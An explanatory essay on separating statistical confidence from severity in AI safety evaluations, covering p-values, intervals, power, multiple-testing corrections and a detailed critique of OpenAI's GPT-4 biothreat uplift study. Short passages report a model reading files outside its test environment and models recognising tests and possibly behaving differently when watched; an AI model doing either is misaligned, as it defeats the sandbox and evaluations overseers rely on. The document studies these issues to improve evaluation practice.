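# Separating how sure we are of an AI model's flaw from how bad it is

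## What p-values, confidence intervals, effect sizes and severity each say

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release. In a typical test, or evaluation, testers send the model a set of prompts, grade the replies and count the failures, such as replies that explain how to make a weapon or encourage self-harm. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model.

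Readers of a system card need to know how strong the evidence is that a reported failure is real, rather than an accident of the prompts the testers happened to choose, and how much harm the failure would do once people use the model. P-values and confidence intervals help with the first question, while effect sizes and judgements of severity help with the second. Readers often confuse the two questions, and training does not help much. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics, and found mistakes in every group. AI testers often leave the statistics out altogether. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks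 (standard sets of test questions) they examined used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Standard errors, p-values and confidence intervals

Suppose a developer sends 50 harmful requests to an old model and 50 to a new one. The old model gives 2 harmful replies (4%) and the new one gives 7 (14%), so the new model looks worse by 10 percentage points. Another 50 requests would have produced somewhat different counts, though, and the standard error measures how much a result of this kind varies from sample to sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger pool that nobody sees in full. On that assumption, the standard error of a failure rate $p$ from $n$ prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the standard error of the difference between models A and B is

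$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

In the example this comes to 5.6 percentage points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the z-score, here about 1.8.

The p-value is the probability of a z-score at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the two models had the same failure rate. Here it is about 0.08. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that every other assumption behind the calculation must also hold, including the assumption that nobody picked this result for publication because its p-value was small. Traditional definitions leave this condition out. A p-value of 0.08 does not mean there is an 8% chance that the models are equally safe, because the calculation starts from the assumption that they are.

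By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if its p-value falls below a limit that the testers set beforehand, often 0.05. Other limits are possible, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets 0.005 for new causal claims. The z-score is also an approximation, and it is rough when there are this few failures. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, consider Fisher's exact test more appropriate for small samples. It calculates the p-value directly from the number of ways nine failures could be split between the two models, which gives 0.16. Neither test's result is significant at 0.05.

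A 95% confidence interval for the difference is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example it runs from about −1 to 21 points. The 95% describes the method. If the testers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, and all the assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. In practice, one can read the interval as the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The result is not significant because this range includes zero, but the range also includes a difference of 20 points.

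Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the true effect has a given size. Testers can also turn the question round and ask for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that their study would catch with a given power, usually 80%. For two failure rates it is roughly

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE_{\text{diff}}$$

where 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With 50 prompts per model and an old failure rate of 4%, $\delta$ is about 18 points. The new model would have to fail on some 22% of requests before the test could be relied on to notice. If the true rise were 10 points, the test would find it significant only a little over 40% of the time, and the developer would need about 125 prompts per model to bring that up to 80%.

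Few developers publish the minimum detectable effect, but it is easy to add. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that act through software tools, ran about 252 trials per model in each condition. It reports a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points and observed differences of 21 to 57 points. Testers can also detect smaller differences with the same number of prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each prompt, because models tend to do badly on the same prompts and that shared variation cancels out. In one worked example, this cuts the variance by a third.

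### The same comparison with a million prompts

Now suppose the developer sends each model a million prompts, and harmful replies rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, or from 1,000 to 1,200. The standard error shrinks to 0.0047 percentage points. The z-score is about 4.3, the p-value is about 0.00002, and the 95% interval runs from 0.011 to 0.029 points. Chance in the choice of prompts is a very poor explanation for the rise. But the rise is 0.02 points, or one more harmful reply in every 5,000.

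The estimate from 50 prompts was 500 times as large, but the data could not rule out zero. So the first evaluation suggests a large problem on weak evidence, while the second makes it almost certain that there is a small one. Ranking the two by p-value would put the small problem first, because a p-value mixes the size of a difference with the precision of the measurement. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, a difference of 3 with a standard error of 1 and a difference of 12 with a standard error of 4 both have a p-value of 0.003.

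Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a real pair of results like this. On harmful single requests sent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time (±0.73), and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, did so 96.34% of the time (±0.16). If we treat the two results as independent, the gap of 1.67 points is distinguishable from zero whether ± stands for one standard error or for a 95% margin. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply can lead to a death, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14), and Claude Mythos 5, another earlier model, 54% (±14). The newer model looks 6 points better, but even if ± stands for a 95% margin, which is the narrower reading, the interval for the difference runs from about −14 to 26 points. We therefore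 cannot tell from this evaluation whether the model improved or got worse.

### How bad: effect size, severity and exposure

"How bad" has three parts. The effect size is how large a difference is, severity is how much harm one failure does, and exposure is how often people will use the model in conditions where the failure can occur. Only the effect size can be calculated from the counts in a typical evaluation, and how large it looks depends on the scale.

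| Failure rate, old to new model | Difference | Ratio | Standardised difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% to 0.12% | 0.02 points | 1.2 | 0.006 |
| 4% to 14% | 10 points | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 0.20 |

The third row, included for comparison, has the same absolute difference as the 50-prompt example and the same ratio as the million-prompt one. "Harmful replies up 20%" is true of both the first and third rows, but the third model gives 500 times as many extra harmful replies per prompt as the first.

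Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. In Anthropic's single-request test, Fable 5.1's share of harmless replies was 1.7% lower than Opus 5's in relative terms, while its share of harmful replies was 46% higher (5.33% versus 3.66%). Both ratios describe the same gap of 1.67 percentage points.

Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results spread around their average. Researchers use it to compare studies that measured things in different units. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the usual benchmarks (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) but warns that they are rough guides and don't replace knowledge of the field. They work especially badly for rare failures. If a model never used to give lethal advice and now does so once in 1,000 replies, d is about 0.04,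 far below the benchmark for a small effect. Krishnamachari recommends reporting the absolute difference first, then the relative difference, the confidence interval and finally the p-value.

To rate severity, someone has to judge what each failure consists of. Anthropic writes that it deliberately grades harmful requests conservatively to see more kinds of potential failure. In one case counted against Fable 5.1, the model declined to name a drug dose and then explained how to make the injection safer. Many of the flagged replies about illegal drugs actively discouraged their use. Counting such a reply and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each hides how much they differ in harm. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic rates severity separately. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it, and Anthropic called the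 incident "low severity". That label describes how harmful the incident was, not whether it happened, which nobody disputes.

Exposure depends on the product. An extra 0.02 percentage points means 2 more harmful replies in a pilot with 10,000 prompts and 20,000 more in a service with 100 million. The setting also matters. Fable 5.1's rate of appropriate responses in self-harm conversations was 60% without a system prompt, but 94% on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions. The harm therefore depends on how many such conversations take place in each setting. Some analysts multiply rate, severity and exposure to get a single expected harm.

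### Four ways to misread a result

The most common mistake is probably to read "not significant" as "absent". In a study of Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues include, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when it was shown as a significance test, but only 13% did when it was shown as a confidence interval. In the 50-prompt example, this mistake would mean treating an estimated rise of 10 points as no rise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of whether AI helps people do harm, recommends that researchers in such cases test whether the effect lies within bounds they set in advance, instead of writing "no significant difference".

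Rare harms make this worse. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful replies. This result is only weak evidence that the true rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, because it is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, and a factor of 1 would be no evidence. The same result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, so the strength of the evidence from a clean test depends on how rare the harm would be.

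The reverse mistake is to read "significant" as "serious". In 2016 the American Statistical Association stated, as one of six principles on p-values, that neither a p-value nor statistical significance measures the size of an effect or its importance (reprinted in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong*, 2016). In one survey that Lytsy and colleagues review, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant result implies an important effect. This error gets easier to make in AI testing as evaluations get cheaper, because testers can run more prompts, and with enough prompts almost any difference between two models becomes statistically significant.

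Evaluators also compare a measured rate with a limit as if the measurement were exact. Suppose a company will not release a model that fails on more than 10% of harmful requests, and it tests the model on 50. A model whose true rate is exactly 10% has about a 43% chance of failing four times or fewer (a measured rate of 8% or less) and a 38% chance of failing six times or more (12% or more). Whether it passes depends mostly on which prompts were in the test. The new model in the example, at 14%, is over this limit, but the interval for its own failure rate runs from about 4% to 24%.

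The width of a confidence interval describes uncertainty about one number, in this case the average difference in failure rates. An interval from −1 to 21 points does not mean that some users meet no harm and others a great deal. Testing each model on 500 prompts instead of 50 would make the interval about a third as wide without changing anything about the model. The interval also doesn't measure severity, so it would be the same whether all seven of the new model's failures were trivial or one was fatal.

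### Errors that a confidence interval leaves out

Every interval so far covers only sampling error, which comes from testing on some prompts and not others. The intervals can understate even that error if the prompts are not independent. Krishnamachari warns beginners against counting a million related measurements from one experiment as a million experiments. Miller shows that for DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. If the million prompts in the example were variations on a smaller number of scenarios, and the same correction applied, the z-score would fall from 4.3 to 1.4 and the p-value would rise from 0.00002 to 0.16. An analyst who knows how the prompts were grouped can fix this with a better formula, but the remaining errors are harder to fix because adding prompts does not shrink them.

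Graders make mistakes, and at this scale the grader is usually another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the effect for a grader that marks answers right or wrong, and the same algebra holds for harmful and harmless replies. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harmful replies, $q_1$ the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and $q_0$ the share of harmless replies that it correctly passes. The measured rate is then, on average,

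$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

Suppose that both models in the million-prompt example truly give harmful replies 0.05% of the time. The grader catches all of these, but it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the old model's harmless replies and 0.07% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model writes longer replies. The measured rates are then 0.10% and 0.12%, and the difference has a z-score of 4.3 even though the models give harmful replies equally often. Lee and colleagues correct for grader errors by having people label a sample of replies, estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ from it, and widening the interval to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

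Test prompts may not resemble what users type. Kaur treats having enough data and having prompts that represent real use as separate requirements of an evaluation. On this view, a harm rate depends on the method of provoking failures and the rule for scoring them, as well as on the model. Miller's formulas assume random draws from a pool, but 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever examples were easy to get. A confidence interval around a score from such a benchmark can be narrow and correct for prompts of that kind, yet miss the harm rate that users will encounter.

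The model may also recognise the test, a problem that drug trials do not have in quite this form. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the pair correctly between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognising the test could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

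Developers can count how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares that count between evaluations and real traffic, but warns that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites supporting figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 afterwards, the model identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, while its rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

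It is unsettled how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Even when a model is aware of being tested, the test need not be ruined. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task itself makes a model suspicious, and users will set it the same tasks, it should be about as suspicious in real use as in the test.

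## Using significance tests to decide which failures to report

A developer that compares two models on hundreds of behaviours will find hundreds of differences, most of them small, and has to decide which ones to report as failures. The traditional rule is to report those that are statistically significant. The best argument for this rule is that evaluators who ignore it will raise many false alarms.

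### False alarms and the Bonferroni correction

Suppose a developer tests a new model and its predecessor on 200 behaviours, and the two models don't actually differ on any of them. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about 10 comparisons will be significant by chance, and the new model will look worse in about half of those. Engineers would then investigate about five problems that don't exist. After a few rounds, people would probably stop taking the warnings seriously.

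If $c$ tests are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^c$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for 10 tests and 54% for 15, according to *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tests. In an example from *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the term's history, each of five comparisons has to reach 0.01, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 0.05. The correction works even when the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never larger than the sum of their separate chances.

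For 200 behaviours the limit would be 0.00025, which makes real differences harder to detect. The previous section described a true rise in harmful replies from 4% to 14%, which a test with 125 prompts per model would detect about 80% of the time. Under the corrected limit, the same test would detect it only about 20% of the time, and the developer would need roughly 320 prompts per model to get back to 80%. The correction also doesn't filter out very small differences. The rise of 0.02 percentage points measured with a million prompts had a p-value of 0.00002, so it would still count as significant.

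*Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, guidance from a dental research journal, contrasts Bonferroni with the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that testers flag. Testers choose an acceptable share $q$, rank their $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flag the first $k$ results. This procedure is often a better fit for a developer with a list of behaviours to follow up, since a list of 20 with one or two false alarms is still useful.

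A simpler fix for automated evaluations is to rerun the flagged tests with fresh prompts. On average, fewer than one of the 10 chance results in the example would be significant again. Studies with human participants are much harder to repeat.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study of January 2024

The best-known case of a correction changing the message of an AI safety test comes from OpenAI. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) measured whether GPT-4 helped people find information about making biological weapons, compared with using the internet alone.

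The participants were 50 experts with biology PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students with GPT-4 had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

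Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of producing a weapon, in a session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. The researchers also recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate the difficulty.

With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The researchers saw no clear change in the other three measures. They ran a one-sided t-test, which tests only for improvement, on every measure and task in each group. None of the differences was significant after a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI does not state how many tests it counted, but five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50, which would put the significance threshold at 0.001.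 In a footnote, OpenAI adds that if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple tests, "this difference would be statistically significant". It is unclear whether "this difference" means the experts' difference or one for both groups together.

A few people could become dangerous without raising the average much, so OpenAI also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10, the threshold it chose for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with the model than without it. Again, none of the differences was statistically significant, although OpenAI described the effect on the experts' total number of high scores as moderately large.

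OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was "not large enough to be conclusive". The second phrase conflates size with certainty, because whether a rise of 0.88 points is conclusive depends on the number of participants as much as on the rise. "At most" is also too strong, because it puts an upper limit on the effect, which a non-significant result doesn't establish. Some readers went further. A summary on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

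In the body of OpenAI's report, the researchers are more careful. They write that GPT-4 may increase experts' access to dangerous information, and that nobody yet knows how large an increase would matter. They also point out that standard statistical methods are designed to minimise false positives, but in tests of model risk a false negative could do far more harm.

### Marcus's objections

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in his newsletter that the study should leave readers more worried than comforted. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction, which, he wrote, guards against researchers trying many comparisons and announcing whichever one happens to work. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and needed one uncorrected test to answer it.

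Drug-trial practice supports Marcus up to a point. According to *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), a guideline for drug trials, running multiple tests is not a concern if researchers name their primary variables in advance and treat all the others as supporting evidence. But OpenAI does not report having named total accuracy as its primary measure, and presents it as one of five. The correction exists to prevent analysts from picking out a measure afterwards because it is the one that reaches significance. Testing accuracy once in each group, with a significance threshold of 0.025 instead of 0.001, would have been a reasonable middle course. Marcus proposes a follow-up with a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the matter.

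Another problem with borrowing the correction from medicine is that false positives do a different kind of harm there. The US drug regulator wants the chance of wrongly concluding that a drug works to stay below 2.5%, as RAPS's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* reports. Such an error means an ineffective drug on the market, so strictness protects patients. In OpenAI's study, a false positive would have been a needless warning, while a false negative would have meant missing a dangerous model. A strict correction there protects the developer's product and leaves the public with more of the risk.

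Marcus also objected that 25 people per group were too few to show that the model does not help. He is right, and OpenAI writes that the study could detect only very large effects. With groups of that size and a one-sided significance threshold of 0.05, a study has 80% power only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. At the corrected threshold of 0.001, the figure is about 1.1, well above the usual benchmark of 0.8 for a large effect. To detect a medium effect of 0.5, OpenAI would have needed about 50 people per group without the correction and about 124 with it. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also writes that the observed differences could have been significant with many more participants. OpenAI kept the study small partly because every participant learns something about making biological threats.

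Marcus's most striking figure is weaker. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with the model scored at least 8, against 1 of the 25 without it, and he wrote that on one reading the model made experts four times more likely to succeed. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 for these counts. If just one expert in each group had scored differently, the counts could have been 3 and 2. Marcus also chose this task after seeing the results for all of them, and OpenAI treats only a score of 10, not 8, as successful completion of a step. The counts are still compatible with a large effect, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 28 percentage points.

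Marcus found stronger evidence in the pattern across tasks. On all five, more experts reached the threshold with the model than without it. He compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. The comparison assumes that the five results are independent, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the model group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. The probability of this pattern arising by chance is therefore higher than 1 in 32, possibly much higher.

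Finally, Marcus argued that even a tiny effect could matter, because a single expert who succeeds in making a deadly pathogen could cause a catastrophe. This argument is about severity, so a p-value can't refute it. But the study's data don't support it either, because it would apply equally if the measured rise had been 0.1 points, and no experiment with 100 people could rule out an effect that small. To act on the argument, a developer would have to weigh the harm from a missed danger against the harm from a false alarm, and know how scores on a written task translate into real capability. A 2025 trial approached that second question by having people do laboratory work.

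The study also has weaknesses unrelated to corrections. Walsh notes that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so someone with one gap could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong summary observed that experts with only the internet did not seem to do notably better than students. A test that barely separates people with a PhD from undergraduates might also miss real help from a model.

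### Very small effects that pass the test

With large samples, a significance test can flag differences too small to matter. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined whether jailbreaks (conversations in which users get a model to produce harmful content) are more complex than ordinary conversations. It used more than 250,000 user messages to compare three types of conversation on 12 measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary and readability. All 36 pairwise comparisons had p-values close to zero.

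They measured the size of the differences with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. The mean was 0.016. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.016 means that one group's message scores higher 50.8% of the time instead of 50%. Only 3 of the 36 comparisons exceeded 0.15, the level below which the researchers called an effect negligible, and the largest was 0.20, for message length. The small mean therefore doesn't come from large positive and negative values cancelling out.

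Creo and colleagues anticipated this and told readers to go by the effect sizes. But they still summarise the result by saying that jailbreaks are not "significantly" more complex, although every difference was statistically significant.

Small effects are harder to interpret when the behaviour itself could do harm. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched seven language models for biases left unstated in their written reasoning. The models had to decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. Another language model proposed factors that might affect these decisions, such as an applicant's gender or the formality of the writing, and produced pairs of applications that differed only in the factor being tested.

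The researchers then looked at the pairs in which the decision changed. If a factor has no effect, the changes should go in each direction about equally often, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. They tested between 30 and 190 factors per model and applied a Bonferroni correction, so each factor's p-value had to fall below a threshold that ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0016 across models. They also dropped any factor that a model cited in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

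The researchers detected 52 biases, with a mean size of 3.4 percentage points and a range from 1.5 to 6.0. Only 35 had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, even though all 52 had passed a significance threshold of 0.001, which is stricter than the 0.05 that matches a 95% interval. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two independent groups (the Agresti–Caffo method), while their test used the pairs.

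GPT-4.1 favored female loan applicants by an estimated 1.7 points, with a published interval of −0.9 to 4.2. If about 5% of the 2,500 pairs produced different decisions, the low end of the reported range, an interval that uses the pairing would run from about 0.8 to 2.6, which excludes zero. So the 17 biases whose published intervals include zero are not necessarily doubtful.

The reported sizes of the biases need more caution. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because their strict procedure removes borderline findings. Removing those findings probably makes the count of biases too low, but it tends to make the reported sizes too high. Suppose a true bias is 2 points and the standard error is 1 point. At a significance threshold of 0.001, the bias passes only when the estimate is 3.3 points or more, so every published estimate of it would be too high. Repeating the search is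 a better check. When the researchers ran the loan task five times on one model with different random seeds, they found a gender bias every time and a preference for proficient English four times.

They consider a 3% effect meaningful in hiring and lending because it changes about 30 decisions in every 1,000 applications. They leave it to users of the method to judge whether a given factor is unfair. They also accepted missing some real biases so that the ones they reported would be credible. This seems sensible for a method that looks for unknown biases, because an auditor can follow up each finding, but it would be hard to defend in a one-off test for a catastrophic capability.

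### The wider debate over significance

Statisticians have argued about this use of significance tests for decades, mostly in other sciences. In *The Cult of Statistical Significance*, Ziliak and McCloskey (2007) accuse researchers of a "sizeless stare", asking whether an effect exists but forgetting to ask how big it is. They write that running across a busy street is a good gamble to save a child but not to get a packet of mustard, even if the chance of getting across is the same. They read every full-length article in the American Economic Review that used a significance test, and judged that more than 70% in the 1980s and about 80% in the 1990s mistook significance for importance. Other economists have disputed these readings.

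The American Statistical Association took a milder position in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). The statement says that significance does not measure importance, and two of its other principles bear directly on system cards. One is that nobody should base a business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The other is that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and all the p-values they computed. Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar (2019) went further in an editorial, telling researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". Many readers took this for the association's official policy, and its president set up a task force to clear up the confusion.

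The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Rejecting Statistical Significance Tests*, defends testing against the editorial. She accepts that rigid cutoffs do damage, but argues that researchers haven't tested a claim if they can't name in advance any result that would count against it. Preset cutoffs also make it possible to catch people who search for a good result. In one of her examples, a drug company's chief executive announced a significant benefit after the trial had missed its main goal, and didn't disclose that he had found the benefit by searching through subgroups. A US court found him guilty over the press release in 2009. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, makes a related objection to Bayes factors, a popular alternative that compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. She argues that they don't account for how often a method would mislead.

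Mayo's argument also applies to AI companies, except that a developer testing its own model usually hopes to find no effect, whereas the executive wanted to find one. The developer can get the result it wants by testing few people or correcting for many comparisons. But Mayo writes that a non-significant result is evidence that an effect is absent only if the test would very probably have detected a meaningful one. OpenAI's study did not meet that condition, so a defender of significance tests has no more reason than Marcus to read it as "no effect".

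Significance tests are a reasonable way to decide whether to call a difference real, but a poor way to decide what to publish. *The STROBE guidelines and the Αristotelian mesotes curve*, a paper on medical reporting, warns that doctors who rely on corrected results alone might never hear of borderline findings. OpenAI avoided this problem by publishing both the averages and the footnote, which let Marcus challenge its reading.

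Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos have also proposed a way to learn more from a test than whether its result is significant. They call it severity, a confusing name here because it has nothing to do with harm. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) treats severity as a property of a test procedure, a result and a claim taken together. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false.

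The two examples from the previous section show how it works. To test the claim that harmful replies rose by more than 5 points, we calculate how likely a smaller rise than the observed one would be if the true rise were exactly 5 points. We treat the standard errors as fixed in the figures below.

| Observed rise | Claim about the true rise | Severity of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, 50 prompts per model | more than 5 points | 0.81 |
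| 10 points, 50 prompts per model | less than 5 points | 0.19 |
| 10 points, 50 prompts per model | less than 20 points | 0.96 |
| 0.02 points, a million prompts per model | more than 0.01 points | 0.98 |
| 0.02 points, a million prompts per model | more than 0.03 points | 0.02 |

The small evaluation's result was not significant, but it gives very poor grounds for claiming that the rise is below 5 points. Although the large evaluation's result was highly significant, it gives almost no support for a rise above 0.03 points. Mayo and Spanos designed the measure to prevent both misreadings.

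*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* criticizes severity, showing that it does not converge as data accumulate unless the level required for a pass changes with the sample size. Spanos (2008), in *The Cult of Statistical Significance / Book Review*, complains that Ziliak and McCloskey's 320-page book contains no credible example of how to apply their proposal to judge effects by their size. Severity does not solve this problem by itself. A developer can use it to calculate how well a test rules out a rise of 5 points or of 20, but still has to decide which of those rises would be too large.

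## Reporting the size of a failure with its uncertainty

Some statisticians, including Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar in their 2019 editorial, want to stop calling results "significant" or "no effect". On this view, evaluators should lead with an estimate and its interval and let readers decide what to do about it. Evaluators would then report the 50-prompt comparison as "harmful replies rose by 10 percentage points (95% interval −1 to 21)" and the million-prompt one as "harmful replies rose by 0.02 points (0.011 to 0.029)". The labels "not significant" and "significant" leave out both the size of these differences and their uncertainty.

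Intervals only help if people look at both ends. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that checking whether a standard 95% interval includes zero is the same as running a significance test at 0.05. Someone who checks nothing else gets only the test's yes-or-no verdict.

### Miller's recommendations, step by step

Miller illustrates how to calculate these intervals with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which covers school mathematics in many languages. A buyer who counted wins would choose Dreadnought.

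Miller first recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. On MGSM, which has 2,500 questions, Galleon scores 75.3% and Dreadnought 78.0%, each with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2}$, or about 1.3 points, so Dreadnought's 2.7-point lead looks real.

But the 2,500 questions are really 250 problems, each translated into several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in Thai too, so the translations give less information than new problems would. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which for $n$ questions comes to

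$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

To find $D_c$, the analyst subtracts the overall average score from each score in group $c$ and adds up the results. If the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, these differences accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as a single observation. On MGSM, the correction raises the two standard errors to 1.6 and 1.5.

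The next step, pairing the two models' scores on each question, makes the interval narrower. If $r$ is the correlation between those scores, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.37, this comes to about 1.7.

| How the analyst treats the MGSM data | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for Galleon minus Dreadnought |
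|---|---|---|
| 2,500 independent questions | 1.3 | −5.2 to −0.2 points |
| 250 groups of related questions | 2.2 | −7.0 to 1.6 points |
| 250 groups, with the models paired | 1.7 | −6.1 to 0.7 points |

After Miller makes these corrections on all three tests, only Galleon's lead in mathematics is distinguishable from zero, so the model with more wins was the wrong choice.

Miller also recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. A result varies partly because of which questions the testers chose and partly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeating questions reduces only the second kind of variation. In his example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The analyst must then calculate the standard error from the 198 averages, because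 ten answers to one question are not ten independent results.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its replies vary, because this changes the behavior under study. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature raises a model's average accuracy from two thirds to three quarters. The effect could be worse in safety testing. If a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 1% of the time, a tester who makes it always choose its most likely reply may never see the failure.

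### Corrections for small samples

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues accept this for tests with thousands of questions. But the most specialized tests are often much smaller, because each question is expensive to write and grade.

Researchers simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, setting the true success rate themselves, and counted how often the confidence interval contained it. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The standard error formula fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because it gives a standard error of zero. A perfect score on 20 questions then produces an interval with no width, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is certain to be 100%.

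The formula can also produce impossible values. For the old model in the 50-prompt example, which failed twice, it gives a failure rate between −1.4% and 9.4%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate consistent with the observed count and calculates the standard error separately for each one. For the old model, this interval runs from 1.1% to 13.5%. For the difference between the two models, a related method by Newcombe gives −2 to 23 points instead of −1 to 21, a small change that doesn't affect the conclusion.

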